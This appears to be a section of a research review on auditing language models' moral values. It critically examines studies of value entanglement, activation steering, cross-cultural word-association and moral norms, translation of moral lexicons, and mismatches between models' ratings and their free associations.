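*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) is the most thorough study of the problem. It examines whether models distinguish moral goodness from two other kinds, correct grammar and high price. It starts with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue.

For the first test, they wrote each action in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, for a total of 68 sentences. The kidney sentence with the most errors reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." For the second test, they added an irrelevant object at one of four prices, again for a total of 68 sentences. The kidney donor might notice a $25 Casio on the nurse's wrist, or a Patek Philippe costing tens of thousands of dollars.

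Native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to 10, one group for morality and another for grammar, with an average of 41 usable ratings per sentence. The two ratings correlated at only 0.05, so bad grammar didn't make a good deed seem worse, or the reverse. For the second set, the team compared models' price ratings with retail prices rather than people's estimates, so we don't know whether an immoral context would also lead people to value a watch less.

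The same two ratings correlated at 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B and at 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77, although the sentence is grammatically correct and people gave it 8.22. Qwen gave 9.29 to a sentence with a small mistake, about spending one's "retirement saving" on clean water, while people gave it 4.95.

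The table shows results for some of the models. The first column shows how a model's grammar ratings correlate with people's moral ratings, and the second shows how its price ratings correlate with its own moral ratings. Both correlations should be close to zero. The third column shows how well its price ratings match retail prices.

| Model | Grammar and morality | Price and morality | Price and retail price |
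|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

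Cho and colleagues call the mixing of different kinds of good "value entanglement". They found it for grammar in 11 open models and for price in 19 models, including two closed ones, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They report no effect on grammar in closed models, but in their full results the older GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.56, higher than any open model's.

The strongest models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS, showed no clear effect on either test. Parameter count was almost unrelated to entanglement, but accuracy explains part of the difference between models. If a model's price ratings correlate at 0.95 with retail prices, little variation remains for morality to influence. A model that lacks accurate price information about a Patek Philippe may rely on the tone of the sentence instead. But GPT-4o mini's ratings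 correlated at only 0.48 with retail prices and showed no influence of morality, so inaccurate pricing isn't enough to cause the effect.

Some of the entanglement may come from models misunderstanding the task. The price prompt asked models to "rate the sentence" in terms of the value of the object in it, which a weaker model could read as a request to judge the sentence itself. When the prompt defined economic value and told models to ignore moral connotations, the correlation in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 0.89 to 0.01. With definitions in the prompts, 5 of the 19 models still showed a significant effect on price, and 6 of the 11 still showed one on grammar.

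Asking models to reason step by step before rating worked even better. It removed the effect on grammar in all 11 models, and the effect on price remained in only 4 of 19. Giving models example ratings, however, strengthened the effect on grammar in nearly all of them. Association tests and most rating studies require an immediate answer, so they test models under the condition in which entanglement is strongest.

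### Morality affects the other ratings, but not the reverse

Grammar and price had almost no influence on models' moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings, at 0.06 with people's grammar ratings and at 0.00 with price. Cho and colleagues suggest that training may emphasise moral judgment more than other kinds of judgment. The sentences could also contribute, since their moral content is extreme (a massacre, for example) and the priced object is a passing detail, such as a passerby's headphones.

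The team found a similar pattern in the models' activations. For each kind of value, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activations for negative examples from those for positive examples, such as 48 very bad deeds from 48 very good ones. They then measured where the test sentences lay along each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at up to 0.75, and morality again distorted mainly the grammatical positions. The results for price are harder to interpret, because the correlation between moral and price positions was 0.37 in an early layer of the same model but −0.80 in a middle one.

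Next, they interfered with the moral direction while the model was working. If *x* is the model's activations and *d* is the moral direction, scaled to a length of 1, the intervention replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − *α*(*d* · *x*)*d*

Suppose the activations extend 3 units along the moral direction. Setting *α* to 1 reduces this value to 0, which removes the moral information, while setting *α* to 2 changes the value to −3, which reverses the information. The team used 2 because 1 didn't work reliably.

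In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral ratings and human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. But the grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between price ratings and retail prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. Two other models gave similar results. Changing the moral information changed the grammar and price ratings, which is good evidence that it interferes with those judgments. However, some of the improvement may have come from the reversed signal cancelling out moral influence elsewhere in the model.

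Three models already had the overlap before instruction tuning, so that stage isn't its only source. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap begins with the word *good*, which people apply to deeds, sentences and objects, and that later training reinforces it. They also think the overlap could explain why a model trained to write unsafe code may start giving malicious advice, but they have not tested this.

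### Is it morality or pleasantness?

The 17 good and bad actions also differ in how pleasant they are to read about, so the effect could come from sentiment. To test this, the team wrote 17 morally neutral scenes, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They combined these with the same levels of grammatical error and price as before.

For grammar, pleasantness had a much smaller effect than morality. Among the 11 affected models, the correlation with pleasantness was on average less than half as large as the correlation with morality, and it was significant only in Gemma 3 4B. But it was positive in all 11, and with 68 sentences a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, so pleasantness may have a small effect that the test could not detect in individual models.

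Price ratings correlated significantly with pleasantness in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B, they correlated more strongly with pleasantness (0.85) than with morality (0.73). In such models, a general sense of good and bad explains the price results at least as well as morality does.

Cho and colleagues also wrote scenes that pair good conduct with bad luck, or bad conduct with good luck. In one, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In another, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the overpayment. In these scenes, Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.38, which fell to 0.30 after controlling for valence. The correlation between its moral and price ratings was 0.45 before controlling for valence and 0.46 after. They conclude that morality rather than general pleasantness drives the entanglement.

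The evidence supports this more for grammar than for price, and the partial correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They cover one model, and the valence ratings came from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's valence and morality ratings of the original sentences had a correlation of 1.00, even though those sentences include forgiving a brother's killer and testifying against corruption despite threats, which are admirable but hardly pleasant. The valence ratings may therefore partly measure morality. Human valence ratings of the same scenes would make the control much more convincing.

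Another possible explanation for the 0.48 correlation between moral and grammar ratings is that immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in text. The team measured how improbable each sentence was under Qwen2.5 7B. Improbability correlated strongly with the model's grammar ratings (−0.59) but only weakly with its moral ratings (−0.15). Controlling for improbability gives a partial correlation of 0.49, so rarity explains none of the effect.

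### Using evaluation or valence as a stand-in for morality

In this study, moral content influenced ratings of other things. An audit of moral words has the opposite problem, because pleasantness may influence the moral scores. The models rated the bath and the rat for pleasantness, grammar and price, but not for morality. Adding a morality rating would be easy, and a bad moral score for finding a dead rat would be direct evidence of the problem. Until someone runs that test, the clearest examples are the lottery and the wallet, which come from an outdated model.

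When researchers explicitly ask a model for moral ratings, its ratings agree closely with people's, at least for obvious cases like these 17 actions. Evaluation and valence ratings come from questions that don't mention morality. If a model rates *obedience* lower than people do on a good–bad scale, it may represent obedience as less virtuous, less enjoyable or less useful, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Scores that depend partly on sentiment, like those in the eMFD, have the same weakness.

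Scores spread through association networks also mix moral badness with other kinds of badness. The ten worst words in Xiang and colleagues' human network include *vomit*, and the ten worst in Llama's network are a better list of moral wrongs. An auditor who treats the human list as the moral standard would therefore penalize Llama for not ranking *vomit* among the worst words.

Directions based on words can fail in the same way. Cho and colleagues used phrases such as "grammatical" and "poorly written" to build a direction meant to measure grammar in one of OpenAI's embedding models. Sentences' positions along it correlated at 0.68 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.14 with their grammar ratings. An auditor who builds a direction from *kind* and *cruel* should therefore check it against pleasantness ratings before calling it moral.

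Some overlap between moral and other kinds of goodness may be correct, however. People also link different kinds of goodness when they rate words, and Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar structure in models' embeddings. The links in a model may therefore reflect how people use language. A model that kept kindness strictly apart from warmth and beauty would fail to represent much of what people mean by these words.

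This view is compatible with the entanglement findings because the two concern different tasks. People tend to rate kind things and pleasant things similarly across a whole vocabulary, but they can ignore what a sentence describes when asked about its grammar. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can do this too, while Qwen2.5 7B often can't. Morality may also need more than one scale, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports separate directions for the different moral foundations.

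An auditor should therefore compare how much moral and valence ratings overlap in the model with how much they overlap in people. If people's two sets of ratings for the same words correlate at 0.75, a model with the same correlation is using the words much as people do. A correlation of 0.95 would mean that the model hardly distinguishes wrong from unpleasant, and its ratings of words like *surgery* and *bribe* should show where it confuses the two.

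## Norms across languages and cultures, and what comparisons with them show

An auditor who finds that a model links *betrayal* to unusual words has to say for whom the words are unusual. In most studies, the human answers have come from English speakers, about half of them American. People elsewhere may associate and rate moral words differently, so a model that departs from American norms may be close to those of another population. The third premise of the audit argument therefore requires comparable norms from several populations.

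### The norms that exist

The Small World of Words collects word associations in 20 languages, and its *Research resources* page offers finished datasets for six of them. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, describe the newest, which is in German. Jonauskaite, Epicoco and colleagues (2025), in *Free Association Database for a 62-Word Dataset Including Emotion and Colour Terms*, collected associations to the same 62 words from people in 14 countries.

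The widest set of ratings is the atlas that Osgood and his colleagues compiled in the 1960s and 1970s. Teenage boys in more than 20 language communities rated 620 concepts on the three EPA dimensions. Sociologists have since made EPA dictionaries for several countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan and China.

| Norms | Language | Words | People | Collected | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
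| Small World of Words | English | 12,292 | About 90,000 (100 per word) | 2011–2018 | Non-commercial |
| Small World of Words | Dutch | 12,571 | 100 per word | Published 2013 | Non-commercial |
| Small World of Words | Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay | Over 13,000 | 70 per word | 2014–2022 | Non-commercial |
| Small World of Words | Mandarin | 10,024 | 30,504 (55 per word) | 2016–2023 | Non-commercial |
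| Small World of Words | German | 5,877 | 22,026 (55 per word) | 2012–2025 | Non-commercial |
| Small World of Words | Slovene | 1,000 | Over 1,100 (about 20 per word) | Up to 2024 | Non-commercial |
| 62-word set | English, Estonian, French, German, Italian, Lithuanian, Spanish | 62 | 1,439 | Published 2025 | Open |
| American EPA dictionary | English | 2,403 | At least 25 per word | 2012–2014 | Free online |
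| Osgood's atlas | More than 20 languages | 620 | Teenage boys | 1960s and 1970s | In print |

Mandarin also has valence and arousal ratings for 4,923 translated words. Moral word lists are rarer outside English. Matsuo and colleagues tested their Japanese dictionary on Japanese speakers, and researchers have built lists for Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Other researchers rely on machine translation, as Ramezani and Xu did for Spanish.

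The licence for the Small World of Words forbids commercial use and redistribution without permission. A university team can use the data freely for research, but a company auditing its own product has to ask first. Neither may publish the norms alongside its results without permission, which makes an audit harder for others to check.

The English cues include 626 words from the MFD 2.0 and about 2,200 from the eMFD. For the other languages, the number of moral words depends on which moral list an auditor translates. If MFD 2.0 words made up about 5% of the cues, as they do in English, the German set would contain around 300 and the Slovene set around 50. The 62-word set consists of colour terms, emotion words and common nouns, so it is of little use for a moral audit.

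None of the six Small World of Words releases covers an African, South Asian or Middle Eastern language. The project lists collaborators for Arabic, Indonesian and Cantonese but has not yet released finished data for them. Smaller association sets exist for Korean (3,900 cues) and Japanese (2,100). Tjuka, Forkel and List (2021), in *Linking norms, ratings, and relations of words and concepts*, observe that psychologists have gathered word norms for languages with many speakers. Number of speakers can't fully explain the gaps, since there is a finished set for Slovene, which has about two million speakers, but not for Hindi or Arabic, which have hundreds of millions.

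### Why the norms are hard to compare

A word and its translation often have different ranges of meaning. German *Schuld* means both guilt and debt, so Germans may well respond to it with *money*, which few English speakers would give for *guilt*. An auditor who compared the two sets of responses might conclude that Germans think of guilt in financial terms, when the difference comes from the second meaning of *Schuld*.

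Norms for a language also don't necessarily represent all its speakers. *The "Small World of Words" free association norms for Rioplatense Spanish* (Cabana, Zugarramurdi and colleagues, 2024) describes its norms as the most extensive for Spanish, but they come from Argentina and Uruguay and may be a poor guide to moral associations in Mexico or Spain.

The number of people who respond to each cue word affects which responses appear in the norms. Suppose 2% of a population would give *honour* as their first response to some cue. With 100 participants, there is a 13% chance that nobody gives it. With 55 the chance is 33%, and with 20 it is 67%. A model that answers *honour* could therefore look human against the English norms and odd against the Slovene ones, even if English and Slovene speakers had the same associations.

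All these participants volunteered, and they are not typical of their countries. In the German data, 71% are women and 65% of those who gave their education have a degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany. The English sample is 62% women and also highly educated. Participants did not give their politics or religion, which probably matter more for moral words than gender does, so an auditor can't check whether liberals or churchgoers are overrepresented.

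The Londoner who answered "January 6" to *betrayal* was thinking of an event in 2021, but collection of the English norms ended in 2018. A model trained on later text may connect moral words with events that happened after the norms were collected, and an auditor could mistake this difference in dates for a difference in values.

The teams also cleaned their data differently. The Mandarin team deleted 19 taboo cues and masked 85 taboo words among the responses, even in the version it released before other cleaning. Taboo words often concern sex or insults, so a study of sanctity may need some of the missing material. Aeschbach and colleagues used a language model to correct the spelling of the 3% of responses that other methods couldn't resolve. In a test, the model's corrections matched human ones only 66% of the time. Because the model saw the cue and the person's other answers, its mistakes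 probably moved responses toward what a language model would predict. The effect on the whole dataset must be small, but anyone who uses the norms to audit models should start from the raw responses, which are available.

A shorter cue list also causes a problem for methods that spread moral scores through a network. In the English data, 87% of responses are themselves cues, compared with 67% in German, so a network that keeps only cues loses 13% of the English responses and a third of the German ones. Moral scores would then spread along fewer paths in German simply because its cue list is shorter.

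Aeschbach and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing the overall structure of the networks instead of individual words. From each language except Slovene, they took the 5,877 cues that people most often gave as responses, with 55 participants per cue. The networks were similar. The English one had the most links (311,682), 29% more than the German one, which had the fewest (242,330). In the LWOW data, Llama's English network had 72% more links than the human English network. The two studies built their networks differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but Llama's difference from people looks too large to be ordinary cultural variation.

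However, a network's structure does not show its moral content. Two networks can have the same number of links even if one connects *cigarette* with *disgusting* and the other with *coffee*. Aeschbach and colleagues leave a comparison of individual translated cues to future work.

### A moral lexicon in translation

Translation can distort a moral lexicon. *One Model, Many Morals* machine-translated the eMFD from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and then back into English as a check. The similarity between the original and back-translated words ranged from 0.68 for Arabic to 0.81 for Hindi, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

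This check can miss bad translations and flag good ones. If the software translates *duty* with a Hindi word that rarely appears in Hindi text, it may still translate that word back to *duty*. A good Arabic translation may come back as an English synonym of the original word, which lowers the score.

The eMFD is especially hard to translate because it scores forms such as *bring* and *brought* separately. Mandarin verbs have no past tense, so both forms may translate to the same word, which would then have two conflicting sets of scores. Russian past-tense verbs change with the subject's gender and number, so a list with a single translation of *brought* will miss the other forms.

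Even a perfect translation of the eMFD would carry over its American annotators' judgments, so the scores in a Hindi version wouldn't measure how Hindi speakers regard what the words describe.

These problems make some of the study's results hard to interpret. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's explanations contained a weaker moral signal in Hindi than in the other languages. The Hindi explanations may have relied less on moral reasoning, or the Hindi dictionary may have recognised fewer of their moral words. The good back-translation score for Hindi doesn't rule out the second possibility.

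The team also used the translated scores to predict whether 13 models would call an action permissible. Loyalty words in an action's description made a verdict of "permissible" less likely in English but more likely in Hindi. The team sees a partial match with the community-oriented values that other researchers have reported in South Asia, but a few badly translated loyalty words could also produce this reversal. Care words predicted permissibility in four of the six languages, but when the team used moral values measured among native speakers, care had no significant effect in any language. An auditor should therefore validate a translated lexicon with native speakers before using it to compare cultures.

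### Associations in four populations

Association norms need no translated moral list, because each population's own responses serve as the standard. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with people from the United States, Britain, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and mainland China. They used the 881 cues that all four groups had answered, and matched English and Chinese words through an international dictionary. They describe the models as base versions, which normally means versions without instruction tuning, so the study usefully complements the many that tested only tuned models.

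They gave the models an opening about what people "often think of" when they hear the cue, and measured how probable each candidate word was as a continuation, rather than asking the models to produce words. The candidate could start anywhere within a short stretch of text, and they used its highest probability. For a word made of several tokens, they averaged the tokens' probabilities.

This method avoids the random variation of a hundred sampled runs. But averaging token probabilities is questionable, because a word can score well when only one of its tokens is likely. If its two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0, the average is 0.3, although the model would never produce the word. This could distort the Chinese results in particular if the models split more Chinese words into multiple tokens.

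To score the match with a group, they ranked the group's responses to a cue by frequency and gave the *i*-th response a weight of 1/*i*:

score = Σ *h*(*i*)/*i* ÷ Σ 1/*i*

Here *h*(*i*) is 1 if the response is among the model's *K* most probable words and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group's responses to *steal* are, in order, *thief*, *money*, *rob* and *bad* (an invented list). The weights add to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. A model whose top words include only *thief* and *rob* of these four scores 1.33/2.08 = 0.64, while one with only *money* and *bad* scores 0.36.

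The table gives the average scores as percentages for *K* = 20, along with the number of people per cue that the team's own counts imply:

| Group | Llama | Qwen | People per cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42.5 | 35.9 | 59 |
| Britain | 35.9 | 30.0 | 9 |
| Oceania | 33.7 | 28.4 | 8 |
| China | 24.0 | 24.1 | 37 |

Both models matched Americans best and Chinese people worst. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward Western, and particularly American, culture.

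Unequal sample sizes could explain the differences among English speakers more simply. The team cut every group's list to the length of the shortest, about 14 words per cue. The 59 Americans could give up to 177 responses per cue, so their 14 most common words are mostly ones that several people gave. The nine British people could give at most 27, so their list must contain many words that only one person gave, which no model can predict well. A model with no cultural leaning would therefore still match the Americans best, and the scores of the three English-speaking groups follow the order of their sample sizes.

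Drawing eight Americans at random for each cue and recalculating the score would be an easy way to test this. If the American score fell to the level of the other two, the supposed preference for American over British associations would disappear.

Sample size can't explain the low scores for China, which had 37 people per cue. But those scores came from Chinese prompts and Chinese words, so they also depend on how well the models handle Chinese. As a control, Dai and colleagues translated the prompts and the Chinese responses into English. Qwen's score fell from 24.1 to 15.3, while Llama's hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the main results reflect culture rather than language. But the fall in Qwen's score shows that the language of the test can matter a great deal. Translating single words also introduces errors. A fairer comparison would need Chinese speakers' associations with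 English words, or a check of how well each model handles the Chinese cues.

### Moral words among the 881 cues

The dictionary that supplied the cues sorts them into 22 groups, none of which is a moral category. The closest are emotion and values (42 cues, such as *love* and *hate*), law (16, such as *steal* and *accuse*) and religion and belief (11, such as *bless* and *ghost*). Together they make up 8% of the cues. Some of these words, such as *steal*, are moral concepts, but many, such as *joyful* and *court*, aren't.

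Dai and colleagues report that Llama fitted English speakers better on emotion and values, while Qwen, which a Chinese company developed, leaned more toward Chinese associations. This is the result closest to a moral comparison, but they calculated it only on the 30% of cues kept for testing, which included about 13 words on emotion and values, five on law and three on religion. A few unusual words could reverse it, so the study can't establish whose moral associations the two models share. Its method would work on a longer list of moral cues.

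### Steering a model toward a culture

Dai and colleagues also tried to bring the models closer to each group. They first trained them on human associations with the other 70% of the cues. They also had the models learn a matrix *W* for each culture, which shifts the activations *h* from which the model predicts its next token:

*h*′ = *h* + 0.001 · *hW*

To produce British associations, for instance, they apply the British matrix and leave the prompt unchanged. The following scores for *K* = 20 separate the effect of the training from the effect of the matrix:

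| Model and group | Original | With training only | With training and the group's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 42.5 | 76.1 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Britain | 35.9 | 58.9 | 61.9 |
| Llama, Oceania | 33.7 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Llama, China | 24.0 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
| Qwen, China | 24.1 | 44.3 | 58.8 |

Most of the improvement came from learning the task. In Llama, the matrix added only one to four points, and another culture's matrix made almost no difference. The clearest cultural effect was in Qwen, where the Chinese matrix added 14 points.

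In Llama, Dai and colleagues' steering method widened the American score's lead over the Chinese score from 19 points to 47, although they say the method mitigates cultural bias. The model became better at predicting everyone's associations, but it improved most for the group it already matched best. In Qwen the gap stayed about the same, at 12 points before steering and 13 after.

A simpler approach is to tell the model in the prompt that it has a certain cultural background. This raised Llama's American score from 42.5 to 61.0, which is odd if the model already leaned American by default. The score probably rose because the longer prompt also explained the word association task and asked for a direct answer, which the original prompt didn't. To isolate the effect of culture, the team needed to add the explanation without naming a country.

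The steered models also answered questions from the World Values Survey. Llama's match with Chinese answers rose from 49.1 to 53.1, and its match with American answers fell from 53.6 to 51.1. Qwen's match improved by two to six points for all four populations. These results suggest that a model's word associations are connected in some way to its answers about values. But Dai and colleagues don't report survey results for models that had the training without the matrices, so the change may come from the extra training in general rather than from anything specific to a culture.

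### Differences within English

Even the English norms combine groups whose associations differ. *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations* (Wulff, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with the English Small World of Words. The model reproduced some general features of people's responses, but its fit varied between topics and was poor for controversial ones such as religion and nationality. It also represented some demographic groups better than others, with differences between men and women, for example.

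The poor fit on religion is consistent with the differences Xiang and colleagues found between people's and Llama's responses to *religion*. The fit may be poor because developers trained the models to avoid offensive answers, or because people agree less with one another about controversial words, which would lower the best score any model could reach. Comparing one half of the participants with the other on each topic would show how much of the poor fit comes from human disagreement.

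Disagreement among English speakers is more worrying for an auditor than the small differences between Americans and Australians, because a model that matches the average response to *religion* may match believers and atheists equally badly.

### Asking about values in many countries

Questionnaires cover far more countries than word norms do, so they offer a rough check on whether models fit Western populations best. *Which Humans?* (2023) compares models with people around the world on cognitive tasks. The models most resembled people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies, and the resemblance declined with distance from these populations (a correlation of −0.70). The tasks were not specifically moral, and the models are now well out of date.

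In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail and colleagues studied moral values directly. They used questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted by age and sex to match each country's population (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The questionnaire measured care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each country would answer every item, ten times per item. They measured the total error for each country as the distance between the estimated and real scores across all six values, much as Osgood did with three dimensions.

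The models overestimated people's moral concerns in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in the West, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Additional tests alongside the main study covered Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro.

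To check alternative explanations, Zewail and her colleagues then collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concerns. The same pattern appeared with a questionnaire from a rival theory, morality as cooperation, in data from 63 countries. The underestimation therefore doesn't depend on English prompts or on Moral Foundations Theory.

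Part of the pattern may come from how people use rating scales. Respondents in some countries agree more readily with almost any statement, which raises their scores on all six values. If the models' estimates don't allow for this, they will seem to underestimate people's moral concern. The team could test for this by subtracting each country's average score and then comparing relative priorities, such as whether people rate purity above equality. The human sample also came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated people, though their values are probably closer to Western ones, which would make the models' errors look smaller.

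Unlike a word association test, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate other people's values. A model can get Moroccans' values wrong whatever values it expresses itself. The paper describes the errors as stereotypes, which fits a failure of knowledge better than a difference in the models' own values.

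In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as tax evasion, abortion and political violence are. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the similar European Values Study, and were asked in the languages people in each country had answered them in. The model's ratings varied between languages but did not clearly group by language family. They matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

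The model also made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than they are, while slightly exaggerating the differences within each of these two groups. The results depended on the topic:

- **Cheating the public:** The model condemned tax evasion, bribery and fare dodging more strongly than people did, and almost equally in every language.
- **Personal and medical choices:** On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers stayed close to those of Western countries.
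- **Social order:** It was more accepting of the death penalty, suicide and prostitution than people outside the West were.
- **Political violence:** It was generally more permissive than people, and its answers varied more between countries.

Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than non-Western populations on abortion and similar topics. This is probably an error, because those populations are on average less accepting of these acts than Western ones, so a model that answers like a Western country should be more permissive. The paper also describes the difference as negative both for these topics and for social order, where it says the model was more accepting.

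Changing the language of a prompt changes a model's moral answers without reliably moving them toward those of the people who speak that language. Aksoy (2024) gave a moral foundations questionnaire to four models in eight languages and found significant variation in their answers. *One Model, Many Morals* compared models' verdicts on dilemmas with the majority judgments of native speakers. The average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On dilemmas judged by Chinese annotators, models scored highest when the prompt was in Russian. Small models may understand Hindi and Arabic less well, so the low scores don't necessarily reflect Western values. They do show that prompting these models in Hindi doesn't make them judge as Hindi speakers do.

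Stories may be a better test than questionnaires or single words. In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people draw from stories in 14 combinations of language and culture, and compared them with models' answers. People can state a moral in their own words, so the test doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale or on finding an exact translation of a word like *loyalty*.

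The questionnaire results support the general finding that models fit Western populations better, including the low Chinese scores in Dai and colleagues' study, but they don't support the ranking of Americans above British people and Australians. All the models with detailed results were far weaker than those of late 2026, which may have learned much more about other countries and languages.

### Whether a model should match any population

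Vicario and colleagues distinguish between questions with correct answers, on which a model should be consistent across languages, and moral questions, on which consistency could mean that the model ignores cultural differences. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't imply that a model should adopt the average view of people who speak the prompt's language. Someone who writes in English may live in Lagos, and Arabic speakers live in many countries and disagree with one another.

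Pooling all the norms wouldn't solve the problem either, because English speakers supplied the most data and volunteer samples overrepresent educated people. Even a representative world average would hide disagreement, as the English norms may do for *abortion*.

People's associations also include prejudices that a model shouldn't copy, such as the unpleasant connections of *Muslim* in the human English network. An audit that counts every departure from human norms as a defect would penalise models for lacking these prejudices. Norms describe what people think, but word tests can't determine whether a model ought to think the same.

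It seems reasonable to expect a model to know what different populations think. If a Moroccan user asks for advice about caring for elderly parents, the model should understand what people around him are likely to expect, whether or not it recommends meeting those expectations. Zewail and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge, but association tests mix it with the model's own tendencies. Dai and colleagues ask the model what people think of, while Xiang and colleagues ask it for the first words that come to mind. These prompts could give different results for the same model, so an auditor should decide which question matters before choosing a prompt.

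Differences between human populations can still be a useful yardstick, even if no population is treated as the standard. An auditor could measure how far Americans, Germans, Argentines and Chinese people are from one another in their associations with *loyalty*, using equal samples and translations checked by native speakers. If the model falls within that range, it differs from Americans no more than another culture ordinarily does. If it is far from every population, the result deserves a closer look. *Which Humans?* reports a similar result for psychological measures in general, with models' responses an outlier compared with data from around the world.

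However, these comparisons can only cover populations for which norms exist. With the data now available, a model whose associations with *loyalty* resembled those of Hindi or Hausa speakers would also look like an outlier.

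## Whether the tests reflect a model's internals and predict its behaviour

The fourth premise of the audit argument is that a difference between a model's answers and people's reflects how the model represents a concept. The fifth is that the difference predicts what the model does. Researchers can check part of the fourth premise without looking inside the model. If ratings and associations measure the same representation, a model that resembles people on one test should resemble them about as closely on the other.

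### Ratings and associations disagree

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave both kinds of task to 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the free task, the models gave four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, as spontaneously as possible and without synonyms. Another model sorted the answers into four groups: things people can sense, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and verbal associations. In the rating task, the models rated from 1 to 7 how closely each of 751 nouns relates to each of 14 properties, such as colour, emotion and morality.

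The two tasks share 93 nouns and three groups of properties. On these, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.578 on average. The team estimated the human ceiling, the correlation between two panels of people, at 0.738, so the models reached 78.4% of it. On the free task, the models' average correlation was 0.308 and the ceiling was 0.966, so they reached only 31.8%.

These percentages depend on how one defines the ceiling. A model that matched the population's true average exactly would correlate with a panel of people more strongly than a second panel does, because only one side of the comparison would contain sampling error. Its correlation with the panel would be the square root of the panel's reliability. With that ceiling, the figures become 67% and 31%, so the gap between them is smaller but still large.

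The difference in language could also contribute to the gap, but it can't explain most of it. The human answers to the free task come from a study of German nouns, while the models answered in English. When the team repeated the task with an English set of 235 abstract words, the best model reached a correlation of only 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92.

The three models named above gave more verbal associations than people did (45 to 48% of answers, compared with about 26%) and fewer internal states (8 to 14%, compared with 32.5%). Xiang and colleagues called Llama's associations "sterile" based on a flawed measure of emotion. These results support that description with a better measure and much stronger models, although the words tested were abstract nouns in general, not moral ones.

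Larger models were better at rating but not at the free task, where Qwen3 8B scored 0.373 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.264. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Xiang and colleagues used, scored between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Findings from small models may therefore be less outdated than they look, at least for associations.

The prompt affected scores somewhat. When the team asked for the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.266 to 0.343 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.259 to 0.302, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Instruction tuning also seems to lower scores. With identical prompts, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 untuned and 0.37 tuned, and Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 untuned and 0.36 tuned. Most association studies lack this comparison, but it covers only two small models, and the examples in the prompt influenced the untuned versions more.

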